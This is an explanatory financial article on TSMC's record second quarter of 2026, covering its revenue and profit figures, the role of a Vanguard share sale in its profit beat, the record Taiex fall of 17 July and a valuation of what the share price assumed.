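# Investor reaction to TSMC's record second quarter of 2026 and doubts about AI spending

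## What TSMC reported in July 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In July 2026 it reported record quarterly sales and profit, raised its growth forecast for the year and said it would spend more on factories than planned. Its shares then fell. Chip stocks in general were falling at the time, and investors were already asking whether technology companies could keep up their spending on AI data centres, which had driven most of TSMC's recent growth.

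TSMC is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips designed by others, and it sells no processors under its own name. Morris Chang founded it in 1987 on the idea that chip designers would hand over manufacturing to a specialist that did not compete with them. That idea has become more attractive as factories have become more expensive. Teleborsa's *TSMC, ricavi di giugno in crescita del 68% su anno* cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that TSMC held more than 73% of the market for pure foundries in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC's main customers include Nvidia, Apple and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD).

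Money for AI chips reaches TSMC in steps. It starts with the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, that pay for most AI data centres. A hyperscaler orders servers built around AI processors, most of them designed by Nvidia. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it orders wafers from TSMC: discs of silicon that each carry many copies of a chip. TSMC processes the wafers, often packages the finished chips together with memory, and bills Nvidia. Nvidia's own selling price also has to cover design work, software, memory bought from other suppliers and a large profit. A dollar of hyperscaler spending therefore becomes revenue at Nvidia first, and only a fraction of it becomes revenue at TSMC. (Some hyperscalers also design AI chips of their own for TSMC to make, which shortens the path.)

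The companies whose budgets matter most to TSMC mostly buy from its customers rather than from TSMC itself. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, calls them "customers' customers". Peers reported in April, in *TSMC’s Strong Results is One More Bullish AI Sign*, that Wei judged AI demand by what TSMC was hearing from both the chip designers it supplies and the cloud firms that buy from them.

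### The sales figure of 13 July

TSMC made two announcements in July, three days apart, and press coverage often combined them. The first was its monthly revenue report, which covered only sales. TSMC had planned to release it on Friday 10 July but postponed it to Monday 13 July because Typhoon Bavi shut Taipei's financial markets. TSMC (2026) reported June revenue of NT$442.68 billion, up 6.2% from May and 67.9% from June 2025.

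TSMC had already published its April and May revenue, so the June figure completed the quarter. The three months in TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) add up to NT$1,270.38 billion, 36% more than a year earlier. AsiaOne's *TSMC posts record revenue in second quarter on AI demand* (2026), a Reuters report, compared this with a consensus of NT$1,264 billion, which revenue beat by half a percent. Consensus is the average of analysts' forecasts, and investors judge results against it. The figure used here is the SmartEstimate from the data company LSEG, which drew on 20 analysts and gives more weight to those with better records. TSMC gave no profit figure or outlook that day.

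June's 68% year-on-year revenue growth made headlines, but it overstates the improvement because June 2025 was a weak month. Telecom Live's *TSMC reports $9.02 billion in June revenue, up 26.9% Y-o-Y* (2025) recorded a 17.7% fall from May 2025, from NT$320.52 billion to NT$263.71 billion. Had June 2025 revenue held at May's level, June 2026 revenue of NT$442.68 billion would have represented growth of 38%. Year-on-year growth was 17.5% in April 2026 and 30.1% in May. The 6.2% rise from May to June 2026 was good but not dramatic, and is a better measure of what changed in June itself.

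TechSpot's *TSMC posts blowout $39 billion quarter, raising the same old AI question* (2026) reported doubts about AI spending on 13 July, before TSMC had published its profit, though most of the article is good news. TechSpot took the June jump as a sign that orders for AI infrastructure were accelerating, but this is doubtful because June 2025 was weak. It also described investors who had begun to wonder whether technology companies were building more capacity than they would need. It added that debt paid for a significant part of the building, and that nobody could yet see when, or whether, the investments would earn strong returns.

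The evidence for this was thin. TechSpot drew on a Bloomberg report of the same day and gave only one number, an expected $725 billion or more of worldwide investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. It didn't name any investors, say how large the debt was or estimate returns. To counter the doubts, it cited Wei, who had warned in June that TSMC would be unable to meet American customers' demand for years, and the memory maker SK Hynix, which expected shortages to last into the next decade. Both companies benefit from AI spending. They know much more about current orders than about whether the buyers will earn their money back, so their forecasts do little to answer the doubts.

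TechSpot also wrote that much of the $725 billion depends on chips made by TSMC. The equipment does depend on those chips, but most of the money goes to other companies. After the results, *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) put analysts' average forecast of TSMC's 2026 revenue at $171.6 billion. That is less than a quarter of $725 billion, even though it includes revenue from phone and car chips.

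The Italian video-game site Multiplayer.it followed on 14 July with *TSMC cresce del 36%*, under a headline that added that demand for AI chips continues "but frightens the markets". The site repeated the 36% growth for the quarter and the 68% for June, which it took as proof of an unprecedented acceleration in data-centre building. It also cited the industry estimate that spending could exceed $725 billion, and wrote that some investors were starting to question whether the race to build could last. "Frightens" was a strong word for the mood around TSMC itself, whose Taipei shares had closed up 1% on 13 July, shortly before the sales figure came out, and had gained 57% since January by AsiaOne's count.

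Both articles appeared before TSMC had published its profit, guidance or new spending plan, so neither outlet could have been reacting to them. Both outlets were reporting a general unease about AI spending and linking it to a strong sales figure. TechSpot said the full report due later that week, and the capital spending plan in particular, would be the better test.

### The full results of 16 July

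On Thursday 16 July, TSMC released its accounts for the quarter and its guidance, a company's published forecast of its revenue, margins or spending, and its executives held a conference call with analysts. TSMC (2026) reported net income of NT$706.56 billion, up 77.4% from a year earlier, on revenue that was already known. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, was 67.7%. That direct cost includes depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of factories over their useful life. Operating margin also subtracts the cost of research, sales and administration.

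| | Q2 2026 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (NT$ billion) | 1,270.4 | 1,134.1 | 933.8 |
| Gross margin | 67.7% | 66.2% | 58.6% |
| Operating margin | 60.3% | 58.1% | 49.6% |
| Net income (NT$ billion) | 706.6 | 572.5 | 398.3 |
| Earnings per share (NT$) | 27.25 | 22.08 | 15.36 |

The table's figures come from the income statement published with TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026). From the second quarter of 2025, revenue rose by NT$337 billion, while the cost of making TSMC's products (cost of revenue) rose by only NT$24 billion. In LSEG's transcript of the earnings call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang attributed the improvement since the first quarter mainly to cost savings and fuller use of its factories, partly offset by the newer factories abroad.

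High-performance computing accounted for 66% of revenue and smartphones for 22%. The rest came from cars, connected devices and other electronics. TSMC's high-performance computing category includes AI processors, the main processors in servers and PCs, and chips that route data through networks, so 66% is only an upper limit on AI's share of revenue. Revenue in the category rose 20% from the previous quarter, while smartphone revenue fell 4%. The category's 66% share of NT$1,270 billion is about NT$838 billion, which implies an increase of about NT$140 billion. TSMC's total revenue rose by NT$136 billion, so high-performance computing supplied practically all of the quarter's growth. Wei told analysts that higher component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer products.

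TSMC also breaks down its wafer revenue by node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. The 5-nanometre node brought in 33% of wafer revenue, 3-nanometre 30% and 7-nanometre 11%. The newest, 2-nanometre, brought in 3% in its early months of production. Qasim and Tyagi compared the results with analyst forecasts collected by the data service Visible Alpha and found that 2-nanometre revenue was about 51% below forecast. Revenue beat forecasts by 4.2% at the 3-nanometre node and 6% at the 5-nanometre node, which more than made up for the shortfall.

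TSMC forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion. The midpoint, $45.2 billion, would be 12% more than in the second quarter and 37% more than a year earlier. It was also about 3% above what analysts had expected, judging by the size of the revision Qasim and Tyagi recorded afterwards. The company forecast a somewhat lower gross margin of 65% to 67% and raised its 2026 budget for capital spending (on long-lived assets such as factories and machines) to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

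Wei also raised the forecast for the whole of 2026, saying he now expected revenue in US dollars to grow "slightly above 40%". It was the second increase in three months, after he raised the forecast to more than 30% in April. Dollar revenue had grown 40.6% in the first quarter, as Peers reported, and 33.7% in the second, and the guidance for the third implies 37%. To finish the year above 40%, TSMC needs either a third quarter well above its guidance or a fourth that grows much faster than the previous three. Subtracting $76.1 billion for the first half and $45.2 billion for the third quarter from the analysts' full-year forecast of $171.6 billion leaves about $50 billion for the fourth.

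### Why the same revenue appeared as $39 billion and $40.2 billion

TSMC keeps its accounts in New Taiwan dollars but forecasts revenue only in US dollars. Its monthly sales figures are only in New Taiwan dollars, so on 13 July journalists had to convert the quarter's NT$1,270.38 billion themselves. They used that day's exchange rate, roughly NT$32.1 to the US dollar, and got $39.6 billion, which TechSpot's headline rounded down to $39 billion. Three days later TSMC reported $40.2 billion, using the quarter's weighted average rate of NT$31.601. Its figure was higher because the New Taiwan dollar had been stronger on average during the quarter than it was on 13 July.

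Other figures from that week differ in the same way. Reuters' *TSMC Q2 profit jumps 77% to record, far surpasses expectations* (2026) converted the net income to $21.99 billion, compared with $22.36 billion in TSMC's accounts. Teleborsa gave first-half revenue as $74.99 billion, against TSMC's $76.1 billion.

The 1.5% difference matters because TSMC's April guidance for the quarter was $39 billion to $40.2 billion. Revenue of $39.6 billion is exactly in the middle of that range, while TSMC's own conversion puts it at the very top. Quartz (2026) mixed the two conversions, writing that revenue of about $39.6 billion had "edged past" the top of the range.

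Revenue rose 36.0% from a year earlier in New Taiwan dollars and 33.7% in US dollars, because a US dollar was worth slightly more in Taiwan's currency than in the spring of 2025. The full-year growth forecast of just over 40% is in US dollars, so the comparable figure is 33.7%.

### How much of the profit beat came from Vanguard shares

TSMC's revenue was 0.5% above the LSEG consensus and its net income was 11.7% above, a strange gap for a company whose costs analysts know well. Financial News' *TSMC Reports Earnings, Sets New Record for Net Profit* (2026) gave the profit forecast as NT$632.64 billion, which TSMC beat by NT$73.9 billion. Reuters wrote that the profit "handily beat" the estimate, and The Standard's *TSMC posts 77 percent profit jump for Q2 surging past market expectations* (2026) described it as "far ahead" of forecasts from 18 analysts.

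Most of the excess came from TSMC's long-held stake in Vanguard International Semiconductor, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, rather than from making chips for customers. On 15 May TSMC (2026) announced that it would sell up to 152 million Vanguard shares, about 8.1% of the company, to financial institutions. It held 27.1% at the time. Three days later, in a stock-exchange filing, TSMC (2026) reported the sale at NT$160.6 a share, or NT$24.4 billion in all, and a gain of NT$63.2 billion.

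TSMC's gain was more than twice the size of the sale because of an accounting rule. While TSMC had significant influence over Vanguard, it used the equity method, which valued the shares at cost, adjusted for TSMC's part of Vanguard's profits and dividends, regardless of their market price. The sale cut its holding to 19.0%, below the 20% at which accountants normally presume such influence. TSMC then had to revalue the 354.7 million shares it kept at their market value and count the increase as profit, although that increase brought in no cash. If the gain per share was the same on the shares it sold and those it kept, about 70% of the total gain, some NT$44 billion, came from shares that TSMC still owned.

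The gain appears below operating profit in the accounts, so it does not touch the gross margin of 67.7% or the operating margin of 60.3%. TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) show net other gains of NT$65.2 billion for the quarter, nearly all of which must be Vanguard. By TSMC's own reckoning it added NT$2.24 to earnings per share of NT$27.25. The rest is multiplication:

- NT$2.24 × 25.93 billion shares = NT$58.1 billion of net income. (The missing NT$5 billion or so is presumably tax.)
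- NT$706.56 billion − NT$632.64 billion = NT$73.9 billion, the amount by which profit beat the consensus.
- NT$58.1 billion ÷ NT$73.9 billion = 79%.

Without the gain, net income would have been about NT$648 billion, or NT$25.01 a share, still a record. It would have risen 63% from a year earlier instead of 77%. Compared with the first quarter, the increase would have fallen from 23% to 13%, close to the 12% growth in revenue.

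The 79% holds only if analysts had left the gain out of their forecasts. They could have included it, because the filing was two months old and Chang (2026), in *TSMC Divests 152 Million VIS Shares for NT$24.4 Billion*, had reported the NT$63.2 billion for Taiwan's Central News Agency on the day of the sale. If all of them had included it, the whole NT$73.9 billion surprise would have come from the ordinary business.

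The consensus profit forecast of NT$632.64 billion very probably did not include the Vanguard gain. If it had, analysts would have been predicting about NT$575 billion from everything else, barely more than the first quarter's NT$572.5 billion, even though they expected revenue to rise 11% and TSMC's margins were improving. An estimate without the gain comes much closer to the consensus. Applying the first quarter's operating margin of 58.1% to the expected revenue, adding that quarter's NT$29 billion of interest and other income, and deducting tax at either quarter's rate (16.7% in the first, 18.0% in the second) gives a profit of between NT$626 billion and NT$636 billion. The consensus is within that range. Because it is an average, a few forecasters may have included the gain, but most evidently did not.

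Visible Alpha's separate collection of forecasts gives a similar result. Qasim and Tyagi found earnings per share 12.6% above expectations, which implies a forecast of about NT$24.20. Without Vanguard, earnings per share were NT$25.01, a little over 3% above that forecast. They attributed the beat mainly to higher production, with wafer shipments 4.8% above forecast and factories running at 96.6% of capacity, and did not mention Vanguard. Higher production can account for the 3% beat but not for the 12.6% one.

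On the LSEG figures, the ordinary business beat the profit forecast by about NT$16 billion, or 2.5%, which is respectable but much less than the headlines of 16 July suggested. TSMC disclosed the effect, though not prominently. In LSEG's transcript, the sentences about Vanguard are in a passage marked as added by the company after the call. None of the eleven analysts who asked questions mentioned the effect.

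## How the shares moved and what else was pulling them down

TSMC's shares trade in Taipei from 9 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. Its American depositary receipts (ADRs), each representing five Taipei shares, trade in New York, which opens in summer at 9:30 p.m. Taipei time. News that TSMC announces on a weekday afternoon therefore affects the ADR price that night and the Taipei share price the next morning.

TSMC's Taipei shares rose about 1.2% to NT$2,470 on Thursday 16 July, but the market closed half an hour before the call with analysts began at 2 p.m. Buyers did not yet know about the higher spending plan or the new guidance, so the rise shows at most that investors expected good news. Investors first reacted that night, by trading the ADR, and then in Taipei on Friday 17 July.

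The table shows moves from one close to the next, except where it gives an afternoon price. TSMC has by far the largest weight in the Taiex, Taiwan's main share index.

| Session | TSMC, Taipei | Taiex | TSMC's ADR | Nasdaq Composite | US chip stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 July | +1% on the 13th; about NT$2,440 by the 15th | about +0.6% over the three sessions | – | down on the 15th | down on the 15th |
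| 16 July | +1.2%, to NT$2,470 | little changed, at 45,624.98 | −2.3% | −1.47% | −4.29% (Philadelphia chip index) |
| 17 July | −7.3%, to NT$2,290 | −6.47%, to 42,671.27 | down more than 3% in the afternoon | down 1.2% in the afternoon | down |
| 20 July | up | −0.52%, to 42,449.70 | – | – | up |

Chip stocks had been falling on and off for weeks before TSMC reported. On 26 June the Taiex had what was then its third-largest point fall, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex posts 3rd steepest point drop ever as tech stocks hammered* (2026). On 7 July, dpa-AFX's *Asian Shares Slide On Tech Woes* (2026) described investors leaving AI chip stocks because they doubted the boom would last. Chip shares dropped again in New York on 15 July. By midday on the 16th, before TSMC's call, Tokyo's Nikkei was down 2.84% as investors sold chip shares, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *ตลาดหุ้นเอเชียปิดเช้าลบส่วนใหญ่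 นลท.ทุบขายหุ้นกลุ่มชิป จับตาผลประกอบการ TSMC*.

Taipei held up better. The Taiex fell almost 500 points early on the 16th but ended little changed. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex ends little changed as TSMC's rebound erases earlier losses* (2026) attributed this largely to TSMC's recovery from its low for the day. The index was still up about 270 points for the week at that close.

### The ADR fell 2.3%, not 4%

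Reports gave three figures for the ADR's fall on 16 July. It was down about 4.6% before New York opened. It closed down 2.3%, according to *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The technology site TNW reported a 4% fall in *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue. Its stock fell 4%*.

The 4% loss most likely reflects a price from early in the session, as the ADR recovered from the larger loss to the smaller one. The closing figure is the better comparison with the indexes, whose daily moves are also measured from close to close. Unlike the headline, it also reflects the ADR's recovery of half its initial loss on a day when most chip stocks did badly.

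TNW added that TSMC's fall dragged the Nasdaq 100 down 1.4%. It can't have done so directly, because the index contains only companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange and TSMC's ADR trades on the New York Stock Exchange. TSMC's fall could have lowered the index only by changing what investors would pay for other companies' shares, which is possible but much harder to establish.

### The record fall of 17 July

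On Friday the Taiex lost 2,953.71 points, or 6.47%, its largest closing fall in points up to then. TSMC fell NT$180, or 7.3%, to NT$2,290, its largest ever fall in NT dollars. *台積電重挫180元創史上最大跌點 市值跌破60兆* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, put the company's market value at NT$59.38 trillion after the fall.

TSMC's part in the index's fall follows from its weight, which one can estimate from market values. The news list beside 中央社's *台股重挫2953點寫多項紀錄 外資、自營商賣超登新高* (2026) has the Taiex down 2,683 points over the week and the value of all listed shares down by more than NT$8 trillion. Taking NT$8 trillion exactly:

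- NT$8 trillion ÷ 2,683 points = about NT$3 billion of market value per index point.
- NT$180 × 25.93 billion TSMC shares = NT$4.67 trillion, the value TSMC lost on Friday.
- NT$4.67 trillion ÷ NT$3 billion = about 1,560 points, or 53% of the Taiex's fall.

"More than NT$8 trillion" could mean nearly NT$9 trillion, which would lower TSMC's contribution to about 1,390 points, or 47%. On the same assumptions, its weight before the fall was between 42% and 47%. TSMC therefore accounted for roughly half of the record fall, slightly more than its weight, because it fell further than the average share.

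The other half is too large to treat as a side effect. 愛傳媒's *台股暴跌2953.71點創歷史新高 散戶如何逃生？* (2026) counted 1,770 falling shares, 134 of which fell by the Taiwan exchange's 10% daily limit. Shares also fell in markets where TSMC isn't listed. Associated Press' *Asian shares sink, with Tokyo down more than 5%* (2026) reported a 4% loss for the Nikkei in a version published after Tokyo closed; the 5% in its headline came from earlier in the day. Shanghai fell 3.05% and Hong Kong 1.78%.

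The number of points lost is a poor measure of how severe a fall was, because the same percentage loss is more points when an index is higher. On 7 April 2025, after the United States announced its "reciprocal" tariffs, the Taiex lost 2,065.87 points, almost 900 fewer than on 17 July 2026. But it had started that day near 21,300, less than half its July 2026 level, so it fell by about 9.7%, compared with 6.47% on 17 July 2026. The 2025 fall was close to the most that the daily limit allows.

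Record falls in points are common after a long rise. Before July, the record for a fall during trading was 2,694.08 points, set on 8 June, according to 陳 (2026) in *台股崩跌2953點創史上最大跌幅 台積電法說失靈引恐慌 被動元件爆發跌停海嘯*. July's record lasted less than four months. On 6 November the index was down 3,737.67 points at one stage, according to 三立新聞網's *台股盤中／斷頭賣壓宣洩！台股狂瀉3737點寫最慘紀錄 這10檔熱門股全倒*.

TSMC's shares recovered some of their losses on Monday 20 July, but the Taiex fell another 221.57 points. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares extend losses but TSMC bounces back* (2026) reported that TSMC's gain had limited the index's fall. Dealers called the gain a technical rebound, meaning a rise that follows a steep fall without any new information about the company. The wider market recovered on Tuesday, when the Taiex rose by more points than on any previous day. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex posts biggest point gain ever on strong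 tech stock rebound* (2026) attributed the rise to rallies in American and South Korean chip stocks.

### How TSMC did against other shares

A share can fall because of news about its company or because investors are selling its whole sector or market. The simplest way to separate the two is the market-adjusted return, which is the share's move minus the move of its sector or market on the same day. A positive result means the share did better than that sector or market, even if its price fell.

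In New York on 16 July the ADR fell 2.3% and the semiconductor stocks in the S&P 500 fell 4.3%. The market-adjusted return was −2.3 − (−4.3) = +2.0 percentage points. On the first day that investors could trade on TSMC's spending plan, then, TSMC did better than its sector. The comparison is a clean one in that the S&P 500 admits only American companies, so TSMC's own fall is not part of the 4.3%. (The Philadelphia index, which fell almost exactly as much, does include TSMC.)

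The subtraction is valid only if TSMC normally moves by the same percentage as the sector. If TSMC usually moves only 0.7% when the sector moves 1%, it should have fallen 3.0%, and its advantage shrinks to 0.7 points. At a ratio of 0.53, the advantage disappears. A ratio that low is unlikely, because TSMC's Taipei shares had gained 57% since January and the American chip sector nearly 70%, but gains over half a year are only a rough guide to daily moves.

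In Taipei on Friday, TSMC fell 7.3% and the Taiex fell 6.47%. The 0.8-point gap understates how much worse TSMC did than other companies, because TSMC makes up 42% to 47% of the index. Its fall alone took a little over three percentage points off the Taiex. The rest of the index's loss implies that the other companies fell about 5.8% on average, 1.5 points less than TSMC. The same method implies that the other companies lost about 1% on Thursday, when TSMC rose and the index barely moved.

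| Session | TSMC | Compared with | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July, Taipei (before the call) | +1.2% | rest of the Taiex, about −1% | about +2 |
| 16 July, New York | −2.3% | S&P 500 chip stocks, −4.3% | +2.0 |
| 17 July, Taipei | −7.3% | rest of the Taiex, about −5.8% | about −1.5 |
| 17 July, New York (afternoon) | about −3% | six US chip stocks, about −0.4% on average | about −2.6 |

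The last row, which is the least precise, uses the afternoon prices in ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) for Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Applied Materials, Micron and Sandisk. Its average depends heavily on Micron, up 3.5%, and Sandisk, up nearly 2%. Without those two, the average is about −2%, and TSMC trailed it by only about one percentage point.

On both exchanges TSMC did better than its benchmark on Thursday and worse on Friday, and the two differences nearly cancel out. From Wednesday's close to Friday's, the Taipei shares lost 6.1% and the Taiex about 6.5%. The ADR lost a little over 5% between Wednesday's close and Friday afternoon. Part of the Taipei shares' loss on Friday reversed the gain they had made on Thursday in anticipation of the results. Part of the ADR's fall on Friday was probably catching up with Taipei, where the shares had just fallen three times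 as much as the ADR had on Thursday.

The comparison with the rest of the Taiex also makes TSMC's fall look worse, because that group includes banks and other companies that have little to do with chips. The Taiwanese finance site 卡優新聞網 reported in *台股史詩級狂瀉近3千點 台積電遭血洗跌180元* (2026) that, among large Taiwanese chip companies, MediaTek fell more than 8% on Friday, while the foundry UMC and the packaging company ASE fell by the daily limit. All three did worse than TSMC. Journalists pick out the worst losers, so these losses probably overstate the sector's fall. It was presumably between 5.8% and 10%, and TSMC's 7.3% is near the middle of that range.

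### Other causes in the reports

Most of the reports name several causes without saying how much each mattered. Some of those causes can be tested against what else happened on the same days.

Expected interest-rate rises could in principle have pulled the shares down, because higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits far in the future and make it more expensive to borrow for data centres. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) reported that Lorie Logan, president of the Dallas Federal Reserve, called for "modestly" higher rates on 16 July. A day later, ABC News put the odds of a September rise at about 52%, based on futures prices. But fear of higher rates should hurt many kinds of companies, and eight of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose on the 16th. Retail sales had also grown less than economists expected, which is a reason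 to expect lower rates.

Thursday's fall was concentrated in chip stocks, which made up over 20% of the S&P 500, compared with 8% three or four years earlier, according to Paul Nolte, a strategist quoted in The Straits Times. At a 20% weight, their 4.3% fall would have taken about 0.86% off the index. The S&P 500 fell only 0.51%, so the rest of the index must have risen by about 0.4% on average. Friday's losses were broader, with the Dow Jones index down 0.6% by the afternoon, so interest rates may have mattered more that day.

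The fighting between the United States and Iran also seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the selling. The two countries had been exchanging airstrikes for about a week and had almost ended their June truce. If fear of a wider war had driven Thursday's selling, oil prices should have risen, but Xinhua reported that both main crude prices fell by a little over 0.8%. Taiwanese reports gave the conflict more weight on Friday. 三立新聞網's *收盤／台積電重挫180元！台股收盤崩跌2953點 寫下史上最慘跌點紀錄* listed it alongside the losses in American technology shares and worries about AI valuations, and Taiwan's financial regulator said that the fall reflected the international situation. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so its investors have more to fear from a Gulf war than American investors do. But when the conflict broke out in March, the Taiex fell 1,494.77 points in a day, according to 卡優新聞網, about half of what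 it lost on 17 July. It would be odd for one more night of strikes to cause a loss twice as large.

The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next large AI model, fits the timing better. Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 4.5% on the 16th after reports of the delay, and Xinhua linked this to falls in Meta, Nvidia and Amazon. Alphabet's fall directly lowers the Nasdaq but not the chip indexes, because Alphabet is not a chip stock. A late model also doesn't mean that Alphabet will buy fewer processors. The delay could have hurt chip companies indirectly, by making investors less confident that the hyperscalers will get products and income from their spending. That is plausible, but no figure in the reports supports it, and chip stocks had already fallen the day before.

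Memory and storage companies had some of Thursday's largest losses. The Straits Times reported falls of between 5.8% and 12.6% for SanDisk, Western Digital, Seagate and Intel, which it called memory-chip makers. Western Digital and Seagate make hard disks, and Intel makes mainly processors, but Micron, which does make memory, also fell, and South Korea's SK Hynix had had its largest fall ever earlier in the week. TSMC makes almost none of its money from memory, although it depends on the same data-centre orders, so some of its 2.0-point advantage on Thursday came from not being a memory company. On Friday Micron and SanDisk rose while TSMC fell, so memory can't explain TSMC's fall in New York that day.

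Analysts told ABC News that the wider sell-off was profit-taking, meaning that investors were selling to lock in gains after a long rise. Even after Thursday's fall, the sector was up nearly 70% for the year, Micron was up 209% and Sandisk 506%. TNW put the semiconductor index almost 19% below its all-time high. If the 70% and 19% figures cover roughly the same shares, those shares had more than doubled between January and their peak (1.70 ÷ 0.81 = 2.1). SMH, a fund that holds large chip companies, had fallen 9.5% in a month. That drop may be smaller partly because of its starting date, since a fall measured from the peak is always at least as large as one measured from any other date.

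The problem with profit-taking as an explanation is that it fits any fall that follows a rise and does not explain why people sold that day rather than a week earlier. It does predict that the shares with the largest gains will fall furthest. Sandisk's losses on Thursday fit that prediction, but its gain on Friday does not. Ryan Detrick, a strategist at the investment firm Carson Group, gave a vaguer version of the explanation in *Wall St ends lower for the day and week* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, saying that the market seemed to have "chip fatigue".

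Foreign investors sold NT$189 billion more in Taiwanese shares than they bought on 17 July, a record for one day and equal to about 16% of all trading. It was their eleventh session of net selling in a row, according to 卡優新聞網. Not counting the day a typhoon closed the market, the run began on 2 July, two weeks before TSMC's results, so the results can't explain why the selling started, though they could explain why it grew so much on 17 July.

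SinoPac Securities, a Taiwanese broker whose analysis appeared in 愛傳媒, thought that foreign hedge funds were selling whatever they could to meet demands for collateral, and that private investors who had bought with borrowed money were having to sell too. The first claim would help explain why TSMC fell so far in Taipei and bounced on Monday, since a fund that needs cash quickly sells what is easiest to sell. The second is more doubtful. On 16 July the collateral behind Taiwan's margin loans was worth 183.71% of what investors owed. Brokers there normally demand more collateral when that figure drops below 130%, so the collateral in the average account could have lost another 29% of its value first. Some investors had certainly lost more than that, since Walsin, a maker of electronic components, had fallen 52% in three weeks. But 中央社 reported record trading volume in TSMC odd lots, the small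 parcels that private investors buy, and said these investors were buying as the price fell.

### Whether TSMC's news moved the sector

中央社 blamed the fall in TSMC's shares on the company's forecast of a lower gross margin in the third quarter, which fell short of investors' hopes. TNW blamed TSMC's decision to raise its 2026 capital spending plan, previously $52 billion to $56 billion.

Neither works well as a direct explanation. New York's investors knew both figures on Thursday and marked TSMC down by less than other chip stocks. The sums are also far apart. TSMC's planned spending went up by $8 billion, and on Friday its Taipei shares lost about $145 billion of value. Even if TSMC were to waste the whole $8 billion, the loss would come to about 0.4% of what the company was worth on Thursday. A much larger fall makes sense only if investors took the news as a sign of something that would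 last, such as lower margins for years or an industry building too much. (Investors who were already paying for very good news would also react more strongly to any disappointment.)

A sign of that kind would also be evidence about the chip designers and cloud companies, because TSMC's executives hear from both and comment on demand before most of them report. In *Nasdaq Sinks as Chip Stocks Drop Again*, an article for the finance magazine Kiplinger, Venema (2026) wrote that TSMC's fall after its results had put pressure on other chipmakers. In Taiwan the effect is partly mechanical, because TSMC makes up more than 40% of the Taiex, so anyone who sells a fund that tracks the index is also selling TSMC. Investors who want to avoid TSMC's risk may sell its suppliers too.

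The market-adjusted return can't show whether TSMC's news pulled down the whole sector. Suppose TSMC's spending plan had frightened investors into selling chip stocks, and all of them, including TSMC, had fallen 3%. Subtracting the sector's fall from TSMC's would give zero, so the news would seem to have had no effect even though it had caused the whole fall. The +2.0 points for 16 July therefore show that investors did not single TSMC out, but not how much of the sector's 4.3% fall began with TSMC.

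Daily closing prices can't show whether TSMC's news moved the sector, but minute-by-minute prices might. Tokyo was still trading for the first half hour of TSMC's call, and Europe's exchanges opened half an hour after Tokyo closed. If chip shares in those markets dropped within minutes of TSMC giving its margin forecast or spending figure, the news very likely moved the sector. If they were falling at the same pace before and after, it probably did not. Chip shares had already fallen in New York on the 15th and in Tokyo on the morning of the 16th, so some of the selling came before the call.

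Another test is how the shares of TSMC's suppliers moved. More spending by TSMC costs its shareholders money in the short run but is income for the companies that sell it machines, such as Applied Materials. If investors had simply believed the new plan and disliked its cost, Applied Materials should have gained while TSMC fell. Instead, Applied Materials was down 4.6% on Friday afternoon, more than any other chip company that ABC News listed. Either people were selling chip stocks without much regard to TSMC's plan, or they had noticed the plan and doubted that spending on this scale would last. One share's fall on one afternoon is not enough to tell which, but it is evidence against the idea that investors objected to the extra $8 billion itself.

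## What the share price already assumed

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. If TSMC earns what they expected, even a record profit gives them no reason to value the shares differently. Excluding the Vanguard gain, second-quarter profit was only about 3% above analysts' forecasts. One quarter's profit is also a tiny part of a share's value, most of which comes from profits TSMC has yet to earn.

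### What investors were paying for at NT$2,470

TSMC's Taipei shares closed at NT$2,470 on 16 July. Quarterly earnings without the Vanguard gain were about NT$25 a share, or about NT$100 a year at that rate, which gives a price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by yearly earnings per share) of roughly 25. At that level, earnings would take about 25 years to add up to the share price, so buyers were counting on growth. How much growth they were counting on depends on the yearly return they wanted (the discount rate) and on what someone else would pay for the shares later.

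Suppose an investor wants 10% a year, plans to sell after five years and expects the next buyer to pay 20 times earnings. The Taiwanese broker KGI values TSMC at that multiple, which it describes in KGI's *2Q26 財報與法說預覽* (2026) as the average for an upswing. Ignoring dividends, which are worth only about 1% of the price a year:

- NT$2,470 × 1.10⁵ = NT$3,978, the price the investor needs in five years.
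- NT$3,978 ÷ 20 = NT$199, the yearly earnings per share that would support it.
- Growth from NT$100 to NT$199 in five years is 14.7% a year.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Price today | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% growth, 10% discount rate | NT$2,470 | – |
| Growth three points lower | NT$2,160 | −12% |
| Growth five points lower | NT$1,980 | −20% |
| Discount rate one point higher, next buyer still pays 20 times earnings | NT$2,360 | −4% |
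| Discount rate one point higher, next buyer pays 16.7 times earnings | NT$1,970 | −20% |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it because the next buyer will probably want the higher return too. Twenty times earnings is about right for a company that pays out all its profit and grows 5% a year forever if its owners want a 10% return, because 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = 20. If they want 11%, the multiple falls to 1 ÷ 0.06, or 16.7.

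Lowering expected growth from 14.7% to 13.0% a year would cut the price to NT$2,290, where the shares closed on 17 July. Nobody can forecast five years of chip demand to within two percentage points, so the shares can fall 7% without dramatic news.

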